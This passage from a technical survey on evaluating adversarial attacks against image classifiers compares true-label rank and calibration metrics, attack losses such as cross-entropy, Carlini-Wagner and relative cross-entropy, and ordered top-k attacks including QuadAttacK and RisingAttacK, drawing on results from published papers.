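| FGSM | 44.2 | 80.7% | 25.5% | 37.8% | 52.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 306.5 | 100% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 12% | 34.7% | 43.9% |
| MIFGSM, 10 steps | 404.4 | 99.9% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 22.5% | 32.3% |

The printed average ranks seem to count the top class as rank 0. In the 9×1000 row, every attack succeeded, so the true label never ranked first. Counting from 1, the lowest average rank the top-k shares allow is 3.06, but the printed average is 2.6. Counting the top class as rank 1 changes that average to 3.6 and PGD's to 307.5.

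The average rank should be reported with the median, as the 9×30 row shows. Its median rank must be 4 or 5, since 36.9% of the true labels were in the top 3 and 50.5% in the top 5. The average is 20.4 because 10% of the true labels fell below fiftieth place, and on its own it could suggest that the true label usually ended up well outside the top 10. For PGD, the median is also below hundredth place, so its high average isn't caused by a few extreme images.

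FGSM's row is harder to interpret because the attack failed on 19.3% of images and Zhang and Wu don't say whether the top-k shares include these failures. If they do, only 6.2 of the 25.5 percentage points in the top-3 column come from successful attacks.

The table doesn't show that PGD is the better attack, because PGD was untargeted and was allowed to change the images far more. In Zhang and Wu's targeted tests with random targets, the average L2 change was 14.2 for PGD and 0.52 for Carlini and Wagner's attack in the longer setting.

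The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks probably doesn't explain the result by itself. Brama and colleagues found the opposite pattern on an undefended VGG-19, where two targeted attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, disturbed the ranking more than three untargeted ones. After the untargeted attacks, the NDCG over the top ten predictions levelled off at around 0.7, so most of the original order survived. Two of those untargeted attacks search for the smallest change that flips the label, so there is no reason for them to continue once it has flipped.

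The size of the change seems to matter more than the attack's objective. The two settings of Carlini and Wagner's attack have the same objective, but the longer one makes changes less than half as large and leaves the true label much closer to the top. Size doesn't explain everything, because Ganeshan and colleagues found that the true label's rank differed greatly between two losses with equal budgets.

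### When the true-label rank matters

A minimum-norm attack is meant to make the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so it should stop at the boundary of the original class. The true label and the new label have equal confidence there, so a good attack of this kind should leave the true label at rank 2. Marking the attack down for that rank penalises it for making a small change. The longer setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack produces a lower true-label rank than the shorter one because it is better at finding small changes.

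Mopuri and colleagues saw the same behaviour in DeepFool, another minimum-norm attack, which estimates where the nearest boundary lies and moves the image across it. On 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, DeepFool nearly always swapped the first two labels, and it never pushed the original label below third place. The result was consistent across four undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack behaved similarly, although raising its learning rate pushed the original label further down and distorted the images more. Mopuri and colleagues conclude that PGD is superior because it pushes the original label so far down. But they did not hold DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack to the L-infinity limit they set for PGD, so the comparison has the same weakness as Zhang and Wu's.

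Pushing the true label far down the ranking helps the attacker only if the system uses more than the predicted label, such as its five best guesses or its confidence. For example, a system that sends uncertain images to a person might catch an attack that leaves two labels almost tied. For such a system, the evaluator should report the share of wrong labels whose confidence exceeds the system's threshold. If the system uses only the top label, the success rate and the size of the change to the image are enough.

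### Averages across attacks

Averages are riskier when they combine several attacks. *A Critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (Carlini, 2019) objected that DEEPSEC judged each defence by its average result over many attacks. An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so a defence is only as good as its result against that one. A classifier with 90% accuracy under each of three attacks and 0% under a fourth has an average of 67.5%. This is higher than the average of a classifier with 60% accuracy under all four, even though the fourth attack defeats the first classifier every time.

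Carlini also objected that DEEPSEC tested defences with adversarial examples made for undefended networks, and that some of its implementations were incorrect. These faults affect its results, but not the definitions of its confidence measures. Someone comparing attacks on one classifier can still average those measures over images, as long as they calculate a separate average for each attack.

To judge a classifier by rank, the evaluator should keep the worst true-label rank that any attack achieved on each image, then report the median of these ranks and the share that fall outside the top k. Averaging the ranks from a strong attack with those from several weak ones would make the classifier look safer than it is.

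### Attacks on confidence alone

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studies attacks that change the classifier's confidence while keeping its predicted label the same. Such an attack has a success rate of zero by any criterion based on labels. The old label's new rank and DEEPSEC's three confidence measures are undefined, because they are averages over fooled images and there are none.

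The damage appears in the classifier's calibration, which is the agreement between its confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 100 images a confidence of 0.8, it labels about 80 of them correctly. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts images into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch, weighting each bin by its share of the images:

ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

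Obadinma and colleagues describe four attacks. The underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the highest confidence and the second highest, but stops before the label changes. The overconfidence attack pushes the highest confidence towards 1. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence on correctly classified images and raises it on misclassified ones, so it needs to know the true labels. The random attack aims for a randomly chosen confidence on each image. These are the results for an undefended ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, whose accuracy stayed at 88.1% throughout:

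| Attack | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 |

The overconfidence attack did little damage here because the classifier was already confident and usually right. The error would be larger on a less accurate classifier. The attacker did not need the network's gradients for these results, and the other three attacks used a median of about 42 queries per image.

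With K classes, the predicted label must have a confidence of at least 1/K. The error is therefore largest when the confidence is 1/K on every correctly classified image and 1 on every misclassified one. For a classifier with accuracy q, this maximum is q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q), which simplifies to 1 − q/K. For this ResNet-50 it is 0.991, well above the attack's 0.606.

Defences designed to prevent wrong labels only partly protected calibration. Adversarial training on a ResNet-50 lowered the calibration error after the maximum miscalibration attack to 0.431, but also reduced accuracy to 79.0%. Three stronger CIFAR-100 models from RobustBench had errors of 0.209 to 0.248 after the attack. Their errors were already 0.137 to 0.190 on clean images, so an evaluator who reported only the error after the attack would miss that their confidence was unreliable to begin with.

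Detectors also did worse against underconfidence attacks than against ordinary ones. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on CIFAR-100 images, using a score on which 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. One detector scored 90.1 against an ordinary attack and 54.2 against its underconfidence version. The best detector's score fell from 99.8 to 90.2.

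## Choosing the loss the attack optimises

Most tiny changes to an image don't change the predicted label, so the gradient of "right or wrong" is zero almost everywhere. To reach a wrong label, gradient-based attacks therefore optimise a loss that changes smoothly with the logits. On undefended networks, the choice of loss often has little effect on the success rate but a very large effect on the true-label rank.

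### The four losses

In the formulas below, z is a logit, p is a label confidence and K is the number of classes. The attacker tries to increase the loss unless stated otherwise.

Cross-entropy rises as the classifier loses confidence in the true label:

CE = −log p(true) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z(true)

Least-likely-class cross-entropy ignores the true label and raises the classifier's confidence in the class that it considers least likely:

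LL = log p(least likely)

The Carlini-Wagner loss compares only two logits:

CW = z(strongest wrong class) − z(true)

Carlini and Wagner designed the original for a target class and put a floor under it, which turns it into a hinge. In the form that Zhang and Wu use, the attacker minimises:

max(0, z(strongest other class) − z(target))

Once the target class leads by the margin the confidence parameter requires, the hinge is zero and has no gradient, so the attack only shrinks the change to the image. The untargeted CW loss has no floor, so a fixed-budget attack that uses it keeps widening the gap between the wrong class and the true class after the label has flipped.

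Zhang, Benz and colleagues proposed relative cross-entropy. It takes the ordinary cross-entropy and subtracts the average of the values it would have if each class in turn were the true label:

RCE = CE − (1/K) Σₖ CEₖ

Every term contains the same log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which cancels out, leaving the average of all the logits minus the logit of the true label.

### The three-class example

Take the classifier from the first section, with logits of 1, 0.2 and −1.2 for classes A, B and C and confidences of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. A is the true label and B is the runner-up. The gradient of each loss shows which logits the attack tries to raise or lower, and how strongly:

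| Loss | General rule | Gradient on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| CE | Confidence of each class, minus 1 for the true label | −0.36, 0.29, 0.07 |
| LL | Minus the confidence of each class, plus 1 for the least likely | −0.64, −0.29, 0.93 |
| CW | −1 for the true label, 1 for the strongest wrong class, 0 for the rest | −1, 1, 0 |
| RCE | 1/K for each class, minus 1 for the true label | −0.67, 0.33, 0.33 |

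CE, CW and RCE all lower A and raise B, but they affect C differently. CW raises only B. CE raises B about four times as much as C, because B starts with about four times the confidence. RCE raises B and C equally. LL lowers both A and B and raises only C.

Suppose that the attacker could move the logits directly and kept going in the initial direction. The Euclidean length of the change shows how much each loss needs to push A out of first place, and how much it needs to push A into last place:

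| Loss | A loses first place | A reaches last place |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 0.57 | 3.11 |
| CE | 0.58 | 2.38 |
| RCE | 0.65 | 1.80 |
| LL | 1.63 | 2.64 |

CW needs the smallest change to flip the label but the largest to put A last. RCE needs a slightly larger change to flip the label but a much smaller one to put A last. Zhang, Benz and colleagues argue more generally that the common losses, CE and CW, favour fooling the network quickly over driving the example far from its true label. The logits that both losses raise most are already high, and they often belong to classes close in meaning to the true label.

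The three losses are connected by a temperature, a number by which the attacker divides all the logits before applying softmax. A low temperature concentrates the confidence on the top classes, and a high one spreads it evenly. In the example, the CE gradient at a temperature of 0.1 points in almost the same direction as the CW gradient. At a temperature of 10, its direction is about (−0.63, 0.34, 0.29), close to that of the RCE gradient. An attacker can therefore get most of the effect of RCE by raising the temperature in an existing cross-entropy attack.

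A real attack can follow these directions only approximately, because it changes pixels, and each pixel affects many logits at once. Zhang, Benz and colleagues acknowledge this.

### Whether the logits have to add up to zero

Zhang, Benz and colleagues base their geometric argument for RCE on the observation that a trained network's logits for an image add up to almost exactly zero. On an undefended ResNet-50, the sum over 1,000 classes averaged 0.01, while the absolute values added up to about 1,830. The largest average sum for any network was 0.32, on CIFAR-100, where the absolute values added up to 484. The sums stayed near zero for adversarial examples, different initial weights and training sets with very uneven class sizes.

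They have no clear explanation, but suggest that training with cross-entropy is the cause. The components of its gradient with respect to the logits add up to zero, so training doesn't push the sum of the logits up or down. When they multiplied the confidences in that gradient by 1.1 during training, the sum fell without limit, and with 0.9 it rose without limit. Training failed to converge in both cases.

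If three logits add up to zero, they lie on a plane, and each class has its own direction in that plane. For class A, the direction is (2, −1, −1). The RCE gradient points the opposite way wherever the example lies, so the argument is that RCE moves the example away from A as directly as possible.

The gradients hold for any set of logits, whether or not they sum to zero. Adding the same number to every logit also changes neither the confidences nor the ranks. If the average logit is zero, RCE is the true label's logit with the sign reversed, so an attack that only lowers that logit should do about as well. On a network whose average logit can drift, such an attack might lower all the logits by the same amount, which wouldn't change the ranks. RCE avoids this by subtracting the true label's logit from the average. The zero-sum measurements covered only undefended networks, so an evaluator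 of a defended classifier should use the full formula or first check that the logits sum to zero.

The argument also assumes that the classes are arranged symmetrically, which real classes are not. A high RCE doesn't guarantee that the true label ranks low. For example, if the true label has a logit of −2 and the other three labels have logits of 8, −3 and −3, the true label is well below the average but still ranks second.

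### Results on undefended networks

Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested the losses on 1,000 images from a 2017 attack competition, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and 20 steps of size 4/255. They used PGD without its random starting point. These are the white-box results for an undefended ResNet-50, with a smaller budget added for comparison:

| Loss | Success rate, 16/255 | Average true-label rank, 16/255 | Average true-label rank, 4/255 | New label's old rank, 16/255 |
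|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 100% | 391.4 | 276.6 | 21.0 |
| LL | 99.2% | 491.0 | 409.1 | 889.0 |
| CE | 100% | 752.9 | 629.1 | 159.5 |
| RCE | 100% | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 | 570.9 |

RCE put the true label last out of 1,000 classes on essentially every image, even at the smaller budget. The new label's rank before the attack shows how much CW relies on classes that the network already ranked highly. LL does best on this measure because it directly targets a class that the network ranked low.

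Changing the temperature affected the results as expected. The average true-label rank was 77 at a temperature of 1/100, 492 at 1/2, 753 at the usual temperature of 1, 947 at 2 and 999.6 at 8. The rank of 77 is nearer to the lower of the paper's two conflicting figures for CW.

The gradients don't fully explain why CE gives a much lower position than CW. Once a single wrong class has nearly all the confidence, the CE and CW gradients are almost the same. The difference in position presumably comes from the steps when several classes still share the confidence.

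CE had a higher success rate than RCE in the first few steps, so an evaluator who can run only a few steps may prefer CE. However, the results of RCE withstood random noise better, with an average rank of 201 afterwards, compared with 71 for CE.

The gains in rank carried over to networks the attacker had not used. Zhang, Benz and colleagues made the adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on DenseNet-121, first with the plain attack and then with three standard techniques for improving transfer: momentum, random image transformations and gradient smoothing.

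| Loss | Success rate, plain | True-label rank, plain | Success rate, with aids | True-label rank, with aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 76.5% | 14.8 | 98.1% | 77.8 |
| CE | 75.4% | 34.2 | 99.3% | 220.9 |
| RCE | 75.8% | 72.1 | 99.2% | 482.6 |

The success rates differ by little more than one percentage point in each setting, but the rank for RCE is about five or six times that for CW. The order of the three losses by rank was the same on four other target networks and with adversarial examples generated on DenseNet-121.

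RCE also helped targeted attacks transfer. Its targeted version raises the target's logit relative to the average. With the three aids, RCE reached the target class on DenseNet-121 for 70.2% of images, compared with 38.2% for CE. On ResNet-50 itself, RCE did slightly worse than CE, at 98.9% compared with 100%.

When there are fewer classes, a loss that pushes the true label further down the ranking can fool the classifier on slightly fewer images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made with RCE on a ResNet-50 fooled a VGG-19 on 96.1% of images, compared with 98.4% for CE and CW. The average true-label rank was 6.8 out of 10 for RCE and 5.2 for CE.

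The study attacked only undefended networks. Its one adversarially trained network, a ResNet-50, was used to generate adversarial examples for other networks. The closest evidence on a defended classifier is Ganeshan and colleagues' comparison of CE with a margin loss, which did not include RCE.

### How the confidences move during a targeted attack

The loss also affects what happens after the label has changed. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) tracked confidence in the original and target classes during targeted attacks. They made 1,000 adversarial examples with each loss, using ImageNet images and an undefended ResNet-50.

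A targeted attack using cross-entropy (CE) loss can be divided into three stages. In the first, the network gives the original class a confidence of at least 0.9, and CE raises the target's logit and lowers the original class's logit with about equal force. In the middle stage, no class reaches 0.9, and CE spreads its push over several classes and its gradient weakens. In the last stage, the target class has a confidence of at least 0.9 and the gradient shrinks towards zero, so the target's logit levels off. A loss that uses the logits directly can keep raising the target's logit even when its softmax confidence is already near 1 and hardly changes.

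A graph of the confidences can hide this difference because the target class ends up with high confidence under every loss. To compare the losses at this stage, an evaluator should also plot the logits.

The comparison of speed depended on the size of the steps. Ozbulak and colleagues tested CE, its sign-only version (the one PGD uses), a loss that raises only the target's logit, and the Carlini-Wagner loss with a required lead of 20. They first multiplied each gradient by the same constant, then repeated the test with the total change made equal at every step. These are the average numbers of iterations before the label changed to the target:

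| Loss | Same multiplier | Same amount of change per step |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 114 | 55 |
| CE, sign only | 80 | 116 |
| Target's logit only | 134 | 80 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 126 | 95 |

With equal steps, the sign-only version went from fastest to slowest, because taking the sign had made its steps much larger than the others. CE was then the fastest and needed the smallest total L2 change. This is consistent with the three-class example, where CW flips the label soonest, because that example is untargeted and any wrong class will do. Iteration counts varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 28 to 52 in the equal-step test.

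Computing 250 iterations took 5.8 seconds with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 5.6 seconds with CE, so the loss itself does not explain its reputation for being slow. The slowness comes from the attack's search for the smallest change.

### Why cross-entropy can miss a wrong label

Against defended classifiers, the loss can also determine whether the label changes. The CW loss is negative when the prediction is right and zero or positive when it is wrong, as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) sets out formally. CE has no such threshold. If the true label has confidence 0.45 and one other label has 0.55, the prediction is wrong and CE is 0.80. If the true label has 0.20 and a hundred others have 0.008 each, the prediction is right and CE is 1.61. An attack that maximises CE would rank the second result higher.

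*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a case in which maximising cross-entropy (CE) makes the attack fail. A linear classifier has two inputs and three classes, with logits of −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by an L2 distance of up to 0.8. Maximising CE moves it to (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier still predicts the first class. Maximising the margin moves it diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43), where the logits are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier predicts the third class. The true label's confidence is lower after the failed attack (0.38) than after the successful one (0.40).

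A similar failure occurred in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), which used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With CE, APGD could not reduce the accuracy of the CaiT-C network to 0%, even with a budget of 255/255 and extensive tuning. That budget lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so the remaining accuracy was due to the attack failing. The evaluators switched to a logit margin loss.

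### Comparisons on adversarially trained classifiers

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares losses on 29 adversarially trained models from RobustBench and proposes a new one, the probability margin. This is the confidence in the strongest wrong class minus the confidence in the true label. In the three-class example, its gradient is (−0.41, 0.39, 0.03), which is more concentrated on the runner-up than CE's gradient but, unlike CW's, still gives the third class some weight.

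The following figures are averages of their results for each group of models after 100 steps of APGD. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Models | CE | Logit margin (CW) | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| 8 on CIFAR-100 | 41.1% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| 11 on ImageNet | 56.4% | 55.6% | 54.2% |

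The logit margin beat CE on all 18 CIFAR models, by 0.8 to 5.3 points. On ImageNet, CE was better on six of the 11 models. The logit margin has the better ImageNet average only because it led by 7.7 points on one unusual model. Without that model, CE averages 55.3% and the logit margin 55.2%. The probability margin was the strongest of the three losses on all 29 models.

These gaps are small compared with the differences in rank on undefended networks, but they are large enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard. For the CIFAR-10 model with the highest robust accuracy in this comparison, robust accuracy was 73.98% under PGD with CE, 71.76% under PGD with the probability margin, and 71.10% under AutoAttack. Changing the loss closed about three quarters of the gap between PGD with CE and AutoAttack. Xie and colleagues report only robust accuracy, so their results don't show how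 far any of the losses pushes the true label down.

Other losses may be stronger still. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) ran APGD with eight losses on 17 RobustBench models. The most successful loss was always one of four that earlier researchers had found by automated search. CE, the logit margin and DLR (a rescaled logit margin) never came first. The eight did not include RCE or the probability margin.

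Guo and colleagues also tried optimising several losses together, and the choice of losses mattered more than the number. On one large CIFAR-10 model, the success rate was 31.4% with CE alone, 31.2% with a combination of three standard losses (CE, the logit margin and DLR), and 33.5% with a combination of three searched losses. These rates seem to include images that the model got wrong even without an attack, which would raise all three by the same amount. The standard combination also did slightly worse than CE alone on the three other models in this test.

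The value of the loss is a poor substitute for the success rate, even when the loss works well as the attack's objective. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracked the average CE over 20 steps of PGD on two models, one adversarially trained for a budget of 0.1 and the other for 0.2. Their final losses were close, at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed substantially.

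### Matching the loss to the success criterion

If any wrong label within a fixed budget counts as a success, a margin loss is the best starting point, and the probability margin has the strongest evidence behind it on adversarially trained models. Cross-entropy beat the logit margin on several ImageNet models, so the evaluator should also do a separate run with cross-entropy and count an image as a success if either run fools the classifier.

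The Carlini-Wagner hinge suits an attack that seeks the smallest change needed to alter the label, because the loss stops decreasing once the label has changed. With CE or RCE, the attack would keep using part of the change to lower the original label further after the classifier has stopped predicting it.

A targeted white-box attack can use targeted CE or the hinge. CE was faster with equal steps on the undefended ResNet-50, but the hinge is better if the target class must lead by a wide margin. RCE did much better than CE in targeted attacks that had to transfer to another network, although only when that network was undefended.

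If success means removing the true label from the top k, RCE is the natural choice, but it needs enough steps because it starts slowly. On a defended classifier, an evaluator should also run a margin loss and report both success rates, because RCE may flip fewer labels even though it puts the true label last when it succeeds. LL suits the narrower aim of producing a label to which the classifier originally gave a low probability. Its success rate may be low on a defended classifier, as it was in Ganeshan and colleagues' comparison.

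## Forcing the true label out of the top predictions

Relative cross-entropy pushes the true label far down the ranking but doesn't let the attacker choose which classes replace it. In an ordered top-k attack, the attacker chooses an ordered list of k wrong classes, and the attack succeeds only if the classifier's top k classes match that list exactly. Because the list excludes the true label, every success puts the true label at rank k + 1 or below.

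An attacker who only wants the true label out of the top k predictions doesn't need to control their order. Order matters when the system or a person checking it would detect an implausible list. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, give the example of a tool that sorts mammograms into seven levels of cancer risk. To delay the treatment of a patient at very high risk, an attacker could force the first three predictions to be "moderate, low, minimal". A jumbled list such as "low, very high, minimal" would be more likely to raise suspicion.

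### The constraint and the extended Carlini-Wagner loss

If the targets in order are t₁ to tₖ, their logits must satisfy:

z(t₁) > z(t₂) > … > z(tₖ) > z(j) for every class j that is not on the list

Zhang and Wu, who introduced ordered top-k attacks, look for the smallest image change that meets this constraint. With k = 1, the method is an ordinary targeted attack.

Their first method extends the Carlini-Wagner hinge by adding up one hinge for each target:

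L = Σᵢ max(0, highest logit among classes other than t₁, …, tᵢ − z(tᵢ))

The first term is zero once the first target class scores higher than every other class. The second is zero once the second target scores higher than every class except the first target, and so on. The sum is zero only when the target classes are the top predictions in the listed order.

Suppose classes A to E have logits of 1, 4, 3, 5 and 2, and the attacker wants the top three to be B, C and A, in that order. D currently has the highest logit, so the three terms are 5 − 4, 5 − 3 and 5 − 1, and the loss is 7. To reduce it, the attack pushes the logits of A, B and C up equally hard and pushes D's down three times as hard.

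B and C were already in the right order, but the loss has no term to keep them that way. Equal changes to the logits would preserve the order, but the attack can only change pixels, and a change that raises A may raise C more than B. Paniagua and colleagues criticise the loss because one step can undo a correct order.

*Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) gives a slightly different formula, whose i-th term uses the lowest logit among the first i targets instead of the logit of target i. Both versions reach zero in the same cases, but in the 2020 version several terms can push up the logit of the same lagging target. The two papers report identical top-5 results for ResNet-50, so readers can't tell which formula produced them. Anyone who reuses the loss should state which version they use.

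### Adversarial distillation

Distillation normally trains one network to copy the output probabilities of another. In adversarial distillation, Zhang and Wu's second method, the attacker writes down the desired probabilities and changes the image until the classifier's output resembles them. For a top-5 attack, the steps are:

1. Give the first target a logit of 10 and each later target 0.3 less than the one before, which makes 10, 9.7, 9.4, 9.1 and 8.8.
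2. Give every other class a logit equal to its average similarity to the five targets, multiplied by a weight. The similarity compares word vectors for the class names and lies between −1 and 1. A weight of 0 switches this term off.
3. Apply softmax to turn the logits into desired probabilities.
4. Change the image to minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the classifier's probabilities and the desired ones, plus a penalty for the size of the change.

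With 1,000 classes and the similarity term off, the exponentials of the five target logits add up to about 66,022. The other 995 classes have a logit of practically 0, so each contributes 1. Dividing by the total of 67,017 gives:

| Class | Desired logit | Desired probability |
|---|---|---|
| First target | 10 | 0.33 |
| Second target | 9.7 | 0.24 |
| Third target | 9.4 | 0.18 |
| Fourth target | 9.1 | 0.13 |
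| Fifth target | 8.8 | 0.10 |
| True label | 0 | 0.000015 |
| Each of the other 994 classes | 0 | 0.000015 |

The KL divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities p are from the desired probabilities q:

KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

If the classifier gives the true label all its confidence, the divergence is log(1/0.000015), or about 11.1. If it gives the first target all its confidence, which would be a perfect result for an ordinary targeted attack, the divergence is still 1.1. The divergence reaches zero only when the confidence is spread over the five targets in the desired proportions.

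The divergence also penalises any confidence left in the true label. Suppose the classifier gives the true label 0.05 and divides the remaining 0.95 among the five targets in the right proportions. The fifth target gets about 0.096, so the top five are correct and the true label is sixth. The extended Carlini-Wagner loss is already zero, but the divergence is 0.37, so distillation continues to push the true label's confidence down.

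Zhang and Wu used a similarity weight of 1 in all their experiments, so the results don't show whether the similarity term helps. The term can't alter the desired probabilities much, since even a class with the maximum similarity of 1 would have a desired probability of only about 0.00004.

### How computation changes the comparison

Zhang and Wu tested both methods on an undefended ResNet-50 with randomly chosen lists of five targets. They used the short and long settings of Carlini and Wagner's attack, with nine trials of 30 or 1,000 iterations. These are the average-case results:

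| Setting | Method | Success rate | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×30 | Extended Carlini-Wagner | 29.3% | 7.94 |
| 9×30 | Distillation | 80.7% | 5.13 |
| 9×1000 | Extended Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 2.16 |
| 9×1000 | Distillation | 100% | 1.35 |

The short setting mostly shows that distillation reaches the constraint sooner. An evaluator who ran only that setting might wrongly conclude that the extended Carlini-Wagner loss is unsuited to ordered attacks, because a single computing budget can't separate a slow method from one that doesn't work. In the long setting, the methods have similar success rates, but the L2 sizes show that distillation also finds smaller changes. Evaluators should therefore use at least two budgets and report both success and size.

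The same thing happens with ten targets, but at higher budgets. In Zhang and Wu's later tests on ResNet-50, both methods failed almost completely at 9×30. At 9×100, distillation succeeded on 51.2% of attempts and the extended Carlini-Wagner loss on 11.8%. At 9×1000, the rates were 98.4% and 64.5%.

Distillation's advantage also depends on the network. On AOGNet-12M with ten targets, it did slightly worse at 9×100 (11.6% against 12.6%). At 9×1000, both methods succeeded on more than 99.8% of attempts, but distillation still made smaller changes, with an average L2 size of 3.43 compared with 4.93.

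The choice of targets matters more when computation is limited. For top-5 attacks at 9×30, the extended Carlini-Wagner loss succeeded 93% of the time when the targets were the five wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image, and 13.4% of the time when they were the five with the lowest. Distillation's success rate fell from 99.9% to 68.6%. At 9×1000, both methods reached 100% on both sets of targets, although the low-scoring targets needed changes two to three times as large.

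### QuadAttacK

QuadAttacK replaces the hand-designed loss with explicit constraints on the order of the target labels. Most image classifiers end with a linear layer, which computes the logits from a list of numbers called features. The requirement that target 1 have a higher logit than target 2 is therefore a linear inequality in the features. Finding the nearest features that satisfy all the inequalities is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software can solve exactly.

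At each iteration, the attack:

1. runs the current image through the network to get its features;
2. solves the quadratic program to find the nearest features that put the targets in the required order, with a gap of at least 0.2 between the logits;
3. takes one gradient step on the image, which moves its features towards that solution and also limits the size of the change.

In the five-class example, suppose that the features are the logits themselves and that ties are allowed. The nearest solution raises A from 1 to 3 and lowers D from 5 to 3. B and C don't change because they are already in the right order.

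Paniagua and colleagues tested the attack on four undefended ImageNet networks, two of them convolutional and two of them transformers. These are the average success rates after one trial of 60 steps:

| Targets (k) | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 84.8% | 97.8% |
| 15 | 94.0% | 98.5% | 70.6% | 93.1% |
| 20 | 25.5% | 91.8% | 59.6% | 75.0% |

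With ten targets and the same 60 steps, distillation reached 10.0% on ResNet-50 and 51.1% on DenseNet-121, but failed completely on ViT-B. With 15 or 20 targets, both older methods failed on every network.

But 60 steps of QuadAttacK take much longer than 60 steps of distillation, because each QuadAttacK step involves solving a quadratic program. On ResNet-50, QuadAttacK ran 2.47 steps per second and distillation ran 32.02. At those speeds, 30 steps of QuadAttacK take about 12 seconds, and distillation's whole 9×30 setting takes about 8. Distillation also did slightly better at these settings in the top-5 results of *QuadAttacK* (2023), with a success rate of 95.0% and an average L2 change of 1.93, compared with 93.8% and 2.54 for QuadAttacK.

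With ten targets, the extra time brings a much higher success rate. Thirty steps of QuadAttacK succeeded on 95.8% of attempts, compared with 20.2% for distillation at 9×60, which takes about 17 seconds.

QuadAttacK's adversarial examples do not transfer easily to other networks, since the attack fits them to the features of one particular network.

### RisingAttacK

A small move in feature space may require a large change to the image. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, therefore apply the constraint to the image directly. Their attack, RisingAttacK, uses the network's Jacobian, a table showing how much each logit would change if each pixel value changed slightly. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, each row has 150,528 entries.

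A quadratic program with that many unknowns and 999 inequalities would take too long, so the attack reduces the problem at every iteration:

1. It keeps the logits of the k targets and the 5k strongest other classes, and summarises the rest in one value. For k = 5 this leaves 31 values and 30 requirements, each of which says that one value must exceed the next.
2. It combines the rows of the Jacobian to show how each pixel affects the gap between one value and the next.
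3. It applies singular value decomposition, which finds up to 30 perpendicular directions in which a change to the image affects those gaps. These directions are the right singular vectors.
4. It solves for the weight of each direction, adds the weighted directions to the image and starts again.

To a first approximation, a change perpendicular to all 30 directions would not affect the gaps. It would only make the perturbation larger, so the smallest useful change must be a combination of the 30 directions. The attack has to repeat the calculation because the Jacobian describes the network accurately only near the current image.

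The attack also alternates between two objectives. When it has not succeeded recently, it searches for the smallest step from the current image, which gets it to the required order quickly. After a success, it searches for the solution closest to the clean image, which reduces the total change. Finally, it trims the largest 0.5% of pixel changes, because a few extreme values would otherwise inflate the L-infinity size.

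One step in the published derivation of RisingAttacK is not exact. It multiplies a set of inequalities by a matrix that can contain negative numbers, and this can change which values satisfy them. The reduced problem may therefore have a different solution from the original, so the case for RisingAttacK depends on its measured results.

Paniagua and colleagues compared it with QuadAttacK on 1,000 ImageNet images and four undefended networks. Each cell gives the average success rate after 60 steps, first for QuadAttacK and then for RisingAttacK:

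| Targets (k) | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.7% / 95.6% | 99.98% / 99.94% | 99.8% / 57.1% | 99.8% / 99.9% |
| 10 | 98.7% / 99.4% | 99.9% / 100% | 91.3% / 99.4% | 97.6% / 99.96% |
| 15 | 94.4% / 98.7% | 98.7% / 100% | 84.0% / 99.9% | 97.5% / 100% |
| 20 | 83.4% / 83.1% | 83.4% / 98.1% | 78.3% / 98.6% | 96.1% / 99.6% |
| 25 | 60.2% / 84.2% | 17.3% / 93.7% | 68.7% / 99.4% | 86.4% / 98.5% |
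| 30 | 20.8% / 66.4% | 0% / 40.7% | 32.7% / 95.3% | 6.4% / 51.5% |

RisingAttacK has its clearest advantage with 25 or 30 targets. With fewer targets, it mainly makes smaller changes. On ResNet-50 with ten targets, its average L2 change was 2.08, compared with 6.52 for QuadAttacK. (The paper's column headings for L1 and L2 appear to be swapped, since the L2 norm of a change can't exceed its L1 norm.)

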